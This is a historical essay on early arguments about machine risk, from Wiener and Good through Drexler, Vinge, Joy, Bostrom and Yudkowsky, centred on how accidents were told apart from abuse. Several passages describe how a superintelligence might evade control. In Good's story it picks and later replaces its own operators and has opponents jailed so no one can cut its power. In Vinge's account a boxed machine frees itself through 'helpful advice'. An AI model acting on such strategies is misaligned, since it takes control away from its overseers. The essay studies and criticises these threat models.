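Much of the difference comes from improvements in the machines. In 1954 Wiener wrote that the time was "not yet ripe" for a chess machine that learned, though he expected one before long. In July 1959 Samuel published his results on a checkers program that learned. Wiener had also limited his earlier reassurance to the machines of the time. He said that the machine's great weakness "saves us so far" from being dominated by it, and that it could not "yet" take account of the huge variety of human situations.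 His later worry about more capable machines therefore did not contradict his earlier view.

But Wiener's argument had changed too. In 1954 he thought a machine could dominate people only if it could cope with the variety of human life, or if society became so uniform that it didn't need to. In 1960 he required neither, arguing that a machine no more intelligent than its operator could cause a disaster by acting before the operator understood what it was doing. He still believed that the brain would for a long time be better than any machine at some level of thinking. He could have made this new argument without Samuel's program, since Dubarle had reported in 1948 that a calculating machine could work out a shell's path in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled human needed at least two days.

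Wiener still feared what rulers would do with machines, although the *Science* article alone gives little sign of it. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, signed in August 1963, he said that he still held the ideas of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The new book condemns the use of automation for personal profit or nuclear war as a modern form of sorcery. It also explains why an obedient machine would appeal to a bad master. Human subordinates can object, and even a questioning glance from one may make him hesitate, but the mechanical slave "will never reprove you". The master can also blame the machine for what he has done. Wiener compared this to Adolf Eichmann's defence and to the blank cartridges that let each member of a firing squad believe he did not kill anyone.

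In the same book, Wiener warned that a goal-seeking machine "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless it is designed to. He connected the two dangers by calling sorcery a two-edged sword that sooner or later cuts the sorcerer. He supported this mostly with legends, but his account of the obedient slave gives a better reason. A servant that never questions orders will carry out foolish ones as well as wicked ones, so its master gains a more useful instrument but loses a warning that might have saved him. On this view, someone who misuses such a machine is likely to become its victim, though a ruler who knew precisely what to ask for might escape.

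By then Wiener had become more specific about remedies. He thought fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, were useful against dangers that engineers already understood but of little value against a danger nobody had recognised. He would not have wanted to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle that let him take over. These were precautions against the machine, and he had little to offer against the sorcerers except moral condemnation.

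### Good and the docile machine

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on secret projects during the war, started from a much more powerful machine. Turing had considered such a machine in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that people would feel "greatly humbled" by machines that thought better than they did, even if they could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Elsewhere that year, he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Von Neumann had also worked out that automata above a certain complexity could build others more complex than themselves, a process he thought could become "explosive".

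*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture for IBM, applied this kind of reasoning to intelligence. Once a machine was capable enough, people could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good thought this might lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines". He said the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

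This passage does not mention governments, generals or gadget worshippers. Good did not say who would set the machines' aim, or which human beings they would serve if human beings disagreed. A machine that helped one country dominate the others would still be serving human beings. Wiener's reply to Dubarle had been almost entirely about this question.

Good gave the idea its lasting form in a paper published in 1965. According to his note, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he drafted it in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, so he and Wiener were writing about these dangers at nearly the same time. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, by definition, surpasses people at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. The result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and repeated improvement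 that leaves human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Chalmers, who analyzes the idea in *The Singularity*, credits Good with setting out the basic argument.

These steps don't justify the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine needs two years to design a better one, and each new machine designs its successor in half the time. All the later generations then arrive within four years, which would be an explosion. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last and takes twice as long, ten generations take more than two thousand years. Good's definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than people are, but it doesn't determine how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

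Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso is circular, because people need the machine's advice to control it but can trust that advice only if the machine is already docile. Good did not explain how it would become docile in the first place. In 1982 he considered a similar shortcut for ethics. Philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years, so perhaps people should build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers. Vinge later complained that Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences.

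The requirement that the machine be "docile" also places no conditions on its owner. A machine that perfectly obeyed an aggressive government, and told that government how to keep it obedient, would fully satisfy the proviso.

Good (1965) begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Gizmodo notes that people who quote the paper's famous passage almost always leave this sentence out. With it restored, the passage's proviso reads as a qualification in an argument for building the machine, not as a warning against it. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If he was right, engineers would have little chance of keeping the later machines safe by examining their design.

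### The machine picks its operators

Five years later Good was more worried, or at least more explicit. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) stresses both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, which he expected within a few decades. He proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. The Serbelloni meeting made a start two years later but did not lead to such an association. The paper also mentions a scheme for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries, a hopeful counterpart to the push-button war that troubled Wiener.

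Some people had suggested that humanity could protect itself by being ready to cut the machine's power. Good replied with a story, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. The machine could recommend who should be appointed to operate it, advising good pay and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, so that no one was left to switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians".

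For most of Good's story, the machine makes recommendations and people act on them, so it does not need to break out of anything. An employer appoints the operators, a treasury pays them, and presumably police and courts deal with the opponents until robots can do that too. Dubarle had imagined skilled players who kept the public ignorant in order to rule it. In Good's story, the machine takes the place of those players and uses methods that human rulers have long used, including patronage, ridicule and prison.

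*AI Risk & Opportunity* takes the lesson to be that switching off the power will fail because a superintelligence will outsmart us. That is fair, but it leaves out the institutions through which the machine outsmarts us. Good's story suggests precautions besides watching the machine's motives. A company could refuse to let the machine advise on its own staff, or give control of the power supply to people whose pay and promotion the machine cannot influence. A sufficiently clever machine might find a way round such rules, but it would need a different plan from the one in the story. The comparison with politicians also supports such precautions. Voters try to judge a candidate's motives but often get them wrong, so constitutions also provide for elections, independent courts and fixed terms of office.

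These arrangements would also be useful against a human owner. If the machine's recommendation can send its opponents to prison, whoever directs the machine can send them there too, and the prisoners may find it hard to tell which has happened. Good's proposal to watch the machine's motives covers only the case where the machine acts on its own, because a machine that faithfully served a tyrant would pass the inspection.

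Good did compare the two outcomes when he considered what would happen if machines took over and people died out. He reasoned that if machines cannot be conscious, their society would be complicated and interesting but would have no one to take an interest in it, so its value would be zero. He gave a negative value to human societies in which most people live in misery while a few live in luxury. He therefore preferred a society of unconscious machines to a human society of that kind, for as long as the human society stayed that way.

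## Drexler, Vinge and Joy, 1986 to 2000: "accidents and abuse" in popular futurism

Good compared the ultraintelligent machine to a politician whose motives need watching. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler treated machines and governments as separate dangers, each under its own heading. His book *Engines of Creation* introduced a wide readership to nanotechnology, by which he meant building things atom by atom with molecular machines he called assemblers. An assembler could in principle make almost anything, including another assembler, so one could soon become billions. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive at about the same time and speed up the engineering. Most of the book is hopeful, but chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", covers what could go wrong.

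### The machines and the states

Under the heading "The Threat from the Machines", Drexler first considered assemblers that copy themselves. He reasoned that they could outcompete living things because they could use better parts than living cells do. Artificial "plants" with inedible leaves might crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. One laboratory accident could start it, and Drexler concluded that certain kinds of accident were too dangerous to risk.

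Drexler next discussed thinking machines. He wrote that AI systems working together might out-think whole societies and, depending on their natures and goals, gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. He drew a different lesson here, that people would have to find ways to live with such machines and make them "law-abiding citizens".

The second heading, "Engines of Power", covers governments, an older threat that Drexler warned readers not to overlook because of the novelty of the first. A state with assemblers could build a huge arsenal very quickly and wage germ warfare with programmable germs. AI systems could design its weapons and plan its campaigns, and if they could also build better AI systems, as in Good's intelligence explosion, the state might gain a decisive advantage almost at once. At home, it could use programs that understood speech to listen to everyone. It might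 even decide to do without its people, since robots would do the work that had made them worth keeping alive. Drexler concluded that an oppressive state must not be the first to develop these technologies.

He summed up both headings by saying that new technologies had always lent themselves to "accidents and abuse", and that these two would do so on a much larger scale.

This separation is clear, and it came thirty years before AI researchers adopted a similar one. Each danger has its own cause and lesson. But the phrase "accidents and abuse" is less precise than the argument it summarizes. "Accidents" fits gray goo, which has no goals. An AI system that gathers power for its own ends is an accident only from its makers' point of view, and precautions against spills aren't designed for something that is trying to get out.

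### States that nobody controls

Separating misuse from loss of control also assumes that governments are users who direct machines towards their own ends. Drexler cast doubt on this in the same chapter. His account implies that nobody controls a state, although people carry out everything it does. He argued that states have evolved much as organisms have, by growing, splitting, imitating each other and conquering. Dogs have evolved largely to please people, because people decide which dogs survive and breed. States have survived by being good at using people, so individuals have far more power over their dogs than over their governments. Heads of state complain that they are powerless, officials follow rules, and voters curse the result. Even a dictator must do whatever keeps him in power.

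Wiener had made a similar point about armies and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood". Drexler did not say so, but his chapter implies that if nobody controls the state, then when a state oppresses its citizens with AI, one system that nobody can correct is using another, which is hardly a case of a person misusing a tool. Drexler also allowed that AI could replace administrators and even leaders, so a state might in principle discard everyone. A state without people, run by machines, would be very hard to distinguish from the machine takeover under his first heading.

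Drexler separated the dangers somewhat better in his remedies. Against accidents he wanted redundant parts and independently designed backups, sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, and limited assemblers that could make only certain products. He also proposed an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. The shield would work against both accidents and abuse, because an escaped replicator and a deliberately released one need much the same response.

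To guard against oppressive states, Drexler wanted the right parties to get the technology first. He thought that a country that suppressed its own research would only leave the lead to others. But being first helps against abuse and not accidents, because gray goo from a democratic laboratory would be just as destructive. Trying to stay ahead may even make an accident more likely if the leaders skip tests for fear of being overtaken. A long lead would give them time to be careful, but they can't count on having one. And if nobody controls a state, it isn't clear that a democracy in the lead would use its advantage as its citizens wished.

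### Gray goo changes sides

Five years later, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991) put both dangers in a chapter title in *Unbounding the Future*. The chapter, which is online as the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, separates them by the user's intention. Peaceful uses cause harm by accident or as an unintended consequence, while aggressive uses cause it deliberately. Drexler and his co-authors therefore asked whether fallible people of goodwill could use nanotechnology safely, and whether the world could keep the peace. They answered the first question with "a clear yes" and the second with "an apprehensive maybe".

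They were confident about the first because they no longer believed that gray goo could happen by accident. In what they called the "Star Trek scenario", engineers build a tiny machine that can consume almost anything and copy itself in the wild, and the clock meant to shut it down fails. They compared this to wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch, when the mistake is to install the dynamite at all and nobody has a good reason to do so. A factory replicator can run on special chemicals, and it could no more survive in the wild than a car could refuel itself from tree sap. Making one that could would take years of deliberate research. The chapter proposes a design rule against making any replicator that can run on an abundant natural compound.

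They concluded that any effort to build such a thing would count as abuse, so gray goo, the model example of an accident in 1986, was now a case of abuse. The argument is convincing for nanotechnology, but it doesn't apply to AI. Factories don't need replicators that can survive outdoors, whereas people do want AI systems that can handle unfamiliar situations on their own. The chapter barely discusses thinking machines, except to say that a few years of their help might make it faster to build defences. Leaving them out makes the distinction between accidents and abuse look sharper than it had been in 1986.

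According to the chapter, "the chief danger of nanotechnology isn't accidents, but abuse", and the likely abusers are governments. Nerve gas is not hard to make, yet terrorists had not destroyed a city with it, while governments had attacked Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Kurds of Iraq with nuclear or chemical weapons. A country with molecular factories could go from a prototype weapon to mass production in days. The preceding chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, adds that economic sanctions would do little against a country that no longer needed to trade.

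The proposed remedies are regulation, arms control and work against terrorism. Anyone could make approved products, but experiments would take place in sealed laboratories so small that a wall one centimetre thick would be like kilometres of rock to the machines inside. A researcher in Texas could run a dangerous experiment in Maine, and only information would leave the laboratory. The closing pages, also on the Foresight Institute's site, contain a warning that policy must weigh private abuse against abuse by the government, since cheap manufacturing also means cheap surveillance. The argument there rests on the assumption that somebody will eventually escape the rules, and that regulation can only buy time to build defences.

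By 2004 Drexler was calling gray goo an "obsolete distraction". Newspapers had garbled his position, and one reported him as saying both that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and that somebody might use it to make powerful weapons. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wished he had chosen a less catchy name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He thought the chief danger lay in the consequences, "both intended and unintended", of what people choose to do under economic and strategic competition. This is broader than abuse because it includes harm that nobody wants but that rivals together cause, which today would count as structural risk.

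### Vinge's superhuman elite

Vernor Vinge thought that machine superintelligence would escape its owners' control, whoever they were. He presented his essay at a NASA symposium in March 1993, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is the symposium text, and *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) appears to follow the magazine. Quotations below are from *Technological Singularity* unless the symposium text is named.

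Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human minds begin to drive progress and people's old models of the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept those dates in *The Technological Singularity*. He argued that a machine of the kind Good had described could not be a "tool" for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits or chimpanzees.

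If this is right, nobody can misuse a superintelligence, because misuse requires a person who can direct the system. Tyrants would be a danger only until the machines became too intelligent for them to control. But rabbits did not design human beings or choose what they would want, and Vinge's comparison depends on the assumption that greater intelligence brings purposes of its own. If the makers of a superintelligence could choose its purposes, it would matter as much as ever who they were.

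Vinge also rejected Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about a year to think for every half-minute outside. Vinge argued in the symposium text that, over some years of this thinking time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set him free. This is a strong argument against confining a machine while acting on its advice. A machine that only searched for proofs, with other programs checking them, would have fewer chances to persuade anyone, though it would also be less useful.

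Drexler's other method was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. For the same reason, he thought laws could not prevent the Singularity. Even if every government were terrified of it, each advance would bring such a large economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure "that someone else will get them first". Like Cade, Vinge traced the loss of control to competition between people and assumed that rivals would always win by taking the risk.

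Vinge looked for a safer route in "intelligence amplification", which would raise human abilities through better networks and closer links between people and computers. He found this "a little scary" as well, because amplifying individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". He thought evolution had taught people to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on "fang and talon". An amplified person who set out to rule everyone else would combine the two dangers, as both a misuser of technology and a superintelligence that nobody could stop. Safeguards that keep machines obedient to people would not help, because this superintelligence would be a person.

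In the symposium text, Vinge also recommended software that would make teams work better together, but noted that in a political setting it would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". He did not develop the point. He mostly advised looking for a good starting push, since he reasoned that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, but he admitted that nobody might know which push was right.

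### The two futures in the Kaczynski passage

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought "accidents and abuses" to a large audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy (2000) recalled that in 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil had given him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil named only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over seventeen years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

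The passage supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. In the first of two possible futures, people let the machines make all the decisions. They accept one machine decision after another because the results are better, until society is too complicated for people to run. Nobody hands over power on purpose, and the machines do not seize it. People could still turn the machines off, but they depend on them so completely that this "would amount to suicide".

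In the second future, humans keep control of the machines. Ordinary people control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate the masses, and a humane one might use propaganda or biology to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. A soft-hearted elite would keep everyone healthy and occupied and treat discontent as an illness, reducing people to the status of domestic animals.

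Few early texts separate the two dangers so sharply. Kaczynski's second future, in which a tiny elite controls the machines, can arise only if humans avoid the first, in which they lose control. On this reasoning, engineers who kept machines obedient would create the problem of who gives the orders. Kaczynski gave no good reason, however, why control should fall to a tiny elite. He merely asserted that such an elite already controls large machines, and he left out elected governments, courts and any other way of sharing that power. According to Kurzweil, Kaczynski's own remedy was to renounce technology altogether, which would prevent both futures but would also mean giving up modern medicine.

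Joy then blurred the distinction he had just quoted. He described Kaczynski's vision as one of "unintended consequences" and compared it to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. That description fits the drift into dependence, but not an elite that decides to exterminate everyone else, because the elite would intend those deaths.

### One remedy for everything

Joy's own warning covered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that these could produce "whole new classes of accidents and abuses", and that for the first time both were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies would require only knowledge. Joy also warned that their products could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once.

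Joy was especially alarmed by the power this might give to "extreme individuals". He had been struck by Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist releases a disease to avenge his murdered family, and he remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician. But he feared accidents just as much. He wrote that genetic engineering could create such a plague "militarily, accidentally, or in a deliberate terrorist act", and that a simple laboratory accident could start gray goo.

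Robots fit this scheme less well. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as they were in 2000, and thought it a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on how such a species might displace people. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that robot companies in a completely free market would likewise compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Competition between firms would cause this harm without a terrorist or a laboratory accident.

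All three cases involve self-replication, which is a property of the technology and not of anyone's motives. This explains why Joy could propose a single remedy, relinquishment, by which he meant restricting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He now thought Drexler's safeguards were naive, since an active shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere.

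Joy cited as precedents the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons that followed. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, an oath for scientists and engineers, and whistleblowers willing to accept serious personal consequences. He admitted that nuclear technology had been easier to police, because its civil and military uses were reasonably separate and radioactivity is easy to measure.

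Relinquishment would in principle prevent both accidents and abuse, because a technology that nobody has cannot harm anyone. In practice it would work better against accidents, since careful laboratories would obey a ban, while people intent on harm would be the most likely to break it. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention that Joy cites as a precedent, then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years.

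### The replies to Joy

Kurzweil (2000) made this objection in October, in *Promise and Peril*. He shared Joy's fears and had often defended them against sceptics, but he argued that a broad ban would push research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". He wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, giving up particular designs rather than whole fields. Nanotechnologists might agree, for example, not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a replicator carries no instructions for copying itself and has to get them from a secure central server, so it can't multiply once the server stops sending them. This is a good safeguard against accidents, but a terrorist would leave it out. Kurzweil therefore also called for regulation, defensive technologies and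 police surveillance, though he acknowledged that surveillance would be hard to reconcile with privacy.

In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More argued that relinquishment was hopeless because six billion people would never agree to it, and wrong because it would condemn many of them to diseases that the new technologies could cure. He distinguished hostile or careless developers from "runaway independent superintelligent AI", but like Joy he had one main answer to both, which was that open societies should develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves. This might well help against an enemy's engineered germs, since a country that understands a germ is better placed to stop it. The argument is much less convincing for runaway AI, because a country that hurries to build superintelligent machines also brings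 that danger closer, unless its safety research moves faster still. More also suggested that people merge with the technology so that there would no longer be two sides, though Vinge had already seen that this could create an elite.

Joy's best-known critics were John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. In their first reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued that in the 1950s, both the enthusiasts who promised a nuclear power plant in every home and the pessimists who foresaw apocalypse had looked only at the technology. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours then slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable too, until consumers refused to buy them. Brown and Duguid said that futurists count "1, 2, 3 .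 . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

Brown and Duguid were least worried about robots. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and that robots would be no threat until they could survive a committee meeting or pass a law. The claim about linguistic competence has not held up. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), also cited a poll at a robotics conference, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

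In their longer reply, Brown and Duguid wrote that Joy worried less about malicious people getting hold of the new technologies than about the technologies getting "out of hand altogether". This is only half true, because Joy's article says a lot about extreme individuals, and Brown and Duguid had quoted some of those lines a few paragraphs earlier. But the reading suits their best argument, which is that replicators depend on their surroundings. Early artificial ones would be feeble and survive only in special conditions, so people could contain them by controlling those conditions. This is more reassuring about an escape than about a malicious biologist, who would choose a germ that already thrives in human bodies. Brown and Duguid answered that laboratories watch one another closely and that societies can organise against an epidemic. They expected such measures to keep the harm well short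 of the end of humanity, but not to prevent all of it.

They also worried that an exaggerated fear of new technology might make civil liberties look expendable. The economist Thomas Malthus's mistaken prediction that population would outrun food had helped to justify harsh laws against the poor in the same way. Their concern counts against both Joy's inspections and Kurzweil's surveillance.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose what to relinquish. In excerpts quoted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad for society. In *Ethical robots*, the logician Selmer Bringsjord (2008) found that Joy's argument about robots failed, and concluded that people should fear "not robots, but what some of us may do with robots".

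### Where the labels may have come from

Joy very probably took "accidents and abuses" from Drexler, since he described rereading *Engines of Creation* the previous summer and being struck by its section on dangers. Nanotechnologists also kept the pair. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, bases its case for tight regulation on "the potential for accident and abuse". AI researchers began using almost the same words, accidents and misuse, around 2016 to 2018.

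The wording could plausibly have passed from nanotechnology to AI. Drexler's readers included several of the people who first took up the safety of superintelligence, and Bostrom's early list of threats to human survival had separate entries for deliberate and accidental disasters with nanotechnology. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the words are common. The 1991 chapter presents it as a truism that almost any technology is subject to "use, misuse, abuse, and accidents". Biology is another possible source, since *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that guidelines against accidents and foreseeable abuses already existed for biotechnology when those for nanotechnology were still proposals. Both nanotechnologists and AI researchers may have borrowed from biologists, or each group may have arrived at the same words independently. A citation, a draft or a participant's recollection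 could settle the question.

AI researchers may have inherited the pairing of accidents and abuse from Drexler, but they did not inherit his priorities. By 1991 he considered accidents manageable and abuse the harder danger, largely because a nanomachine does only what somebody designed it to do. The next writers on superintelligence doubted that this would be true of a thinking machine.

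## Yudkowsky and Bostrom, 2001 to 2014: the control problem becomes a subject of its own

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists deliberate and accidental nanotechnology disasters separately, much as Drexler had, but does not divide superintelligence in the same way. It covers disasters that would either wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit what it could become, and sorts them by outcome. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into beings with much greater powers, a stage Bostrom calls posthumanity. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

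Seven of the entries bear on nanotechnology or thinking machines.

| Entry | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Bang | A malicious person releases destructive replicators, or an arms race between states ends in war |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | Bang | Its makers mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind |
| Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | Bang | Replicators escape because of poor engineering |
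| Takeover by a transcending upload | Shriek | A human mind copied into a computer makes itself superintelligent and imposes its own preferences |
| Flawed superintelligence | Shriek | A badly programmed machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals |
| Repressive totalitarian global regime | Shriek | An intolerant world government, perhaps a small group in control of the first superintelligence |
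| Erosion of values by evolution | Whimper | Competition among uploads and machines favours those that spend nothing on what people care about |

Two entries concern mistakes involving superintelligence, but none is named for its deliberate misuse. Bostrom did consider this possibility, writing that a small group might rule the world if it controlled the first superintelligence and "could select its goals". But he classed this case with repressive governments in general, because the resulting world would be much the same. The upload is harder to classify because it combines human misuse with loss of machine control, like the amplified human who had worried Vinge.

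Sorting by outcome splits a single cause between categories. The same programming error is a bang if the machine kills everyone and a shriek if it only takes over. Sorting by outcome also groups unlike causes, listing a selfish upload, a programming error and a group of tyrants side by side. This is reasonable for judging how much humanity stands to lose, since the loss could be equally permanent whoever was to blame, but it is much less useful for prevention. Background checks, for example, might keep a would-be tyrant out of a laboratory but would not prevent an honest programmer's error.

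Bostrom's remedies show more clearly that he worried about who would get nanotechnology, while who owned superintelligence mattered mainly in one of the seven entries. He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the likeliest "bang" and wanted the world to limit assemblers and monitor their use. If a country refused to join, he thought that in an extreme case others should be ready to attack it. He recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and a defence against them.

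He also warned that accidents and intentional acts can be hard to separate. People could in principle have used nuclear technology only for reactors, but governments also built arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, which created a risk of accidental war. Military demands could likewise lead to uses of nanotechnology where nobody can rule out serious accidents. Bostrom did not apply this point to AI, but it would also apply to a government that rushed a superintelligence into service to beat a rival.

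The paper also adds slightly to the evidence that Drexler's pairing of accidents and abuse reached people who wrote about AI. Bostrom presented an earlier version at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute in April 2001 and thanked Bill Joy for discussions.

### Harm without a villain

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the fullest early argument that the main danger from superintelligence is a mistake, not a malicious user. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) argues that people are selfish, resent their masters and abuse power because such traits helped their ancestors reproduce, and that traits this complicated would not appear in a program by themselves. Vinge had assumed that a superintelligence would have purposes of its own, but Yudkowsky asked where these would come from. A short introduction to the theory, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), therefore contrasts a "Friendly" AI with the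 hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, and warns readers about Hollywood's influence.

Kindness is at least as complicated as spite, so it won't appear by itself either. A machine without it will pursue whatever goal its makers have managed to specify. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. It converts the solar system into computing equipment and exterminates humanity in the process. Nobody wanted this, and the AI acts without malice. It can use the matter for its goal and has no reason to leave any of it alone.

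An ordinary program with a badly chosen goal does limited damage before someone switches it off. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in "weeks or hours" and then design its own nanotechnology, after which nobody could correct it. He considered this the most likely outcome, but he also defended it as the right assumption for a cautious designer. Precautions that work for such a rapid change should also work for a slower one, just as a bridge built for far more and far heavier traffic than anyone expects can also carry ordinary traffic.

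The comparison works less well when the danger comes from the machine's owner. Yudkowsky said that a machine that stays kind after gaining enormous power would probably also be kind while running a city's traffic lights. But a machine that obeys its makers however powerful it becomes would serve a dictator just as reliably. Yudkowsky's design avoided this problem only because he did not want an obedient machine.

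Yudkowsky also argued from the scale of the possible harm. A traffic-control AI could kill a few million drivers and pedestrians, while a superintelligence could affect billions of people and the whole human future. On a simple calculation, even a 0.1 per cent chance of the larger disaster would matter as much as the certainty of the smaller one, since one thousandth of the six billion people then alive is six million. This is a good reason to think about superintelligence, but it doesn't show that runaway machines deserve more attention than human tyrants, because a permanent world dictatorship would affect just as many people.

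Yudkowsky's case for putting mistakes ahead of malice also depended on the claim that nobody could yet direct a superintelligence. He made this claim explicitly in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), writing that without a technical solution, "it doesn't matter what the would-be designer of a superintelligence wants". When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. Well-meaning university researchers with venture capital would fill it with tiny smiling faces or reward buttons, which would be no better for the people living there. He expected the researchers to build such an AI first, and he proposed to worry about terrorists afterwards.

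In a draft of a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) also argued that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but many might press one they wrongly believed did something else. AI researchers could build a working mind from pieces they only partly understood, as alchemists mixed chemicals in the hope of gold, and sincerely believe that it would be friendly. Yudkowsky feared this mistaken belief rather than ignorance alone, which need not be deadly because people who know they are ignorant may wait.

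This argument is persuasive about extinction, which hardly anyone wants, but less so about other kinds of misuse, because plenty of people have wanted to rule a country and some have wanted to rule a continent. Someone who would never choose to end the world might well use a superintelligence to defeat their enemies. Yudkowsky would have answered that if nobody knew how to direct the superintelligence, using it against enemies would end the world too.

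### Technical and philosophical failure

Yudkowsky's finished chapter (2008) distinguishes two ways to fail at making a friendly AI, and many projects could fail in both. In a technical failure, the programmers misunderstand their own design, so the machine does not do what they think it does. In a philosophical failure, the machine works as they planned, but they planned the wrong thing and nobody benefits.

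Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds communism into an AI. Many early communists honestly believed that their system would make people happier, but this was a factual belief that experience could disprove. If the programmer makes communism the machine's final goal, the machine will go on imposing it even after learning that it makes people miserable. If the final goal were instead to improve people's lives, the machine could abandon communism once it learned this.

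Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and gestures, and making happiness their basic value. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence might satisfy this training by covering the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles. He compared this to a story, probably a legend, about an army program trained to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. The program seemed to work until somebody noticed that the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so it had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

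Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general way of separating a machine's motives from how it pursues them, with one kind of neural network. He was right that the two are different, and a better learning method might not mistake clouds for tanks. But the problem of the smiling faces does not depend on the learning method. A machine that tries to maximise any measure of happiness may find a way to do so without making anyone happy.

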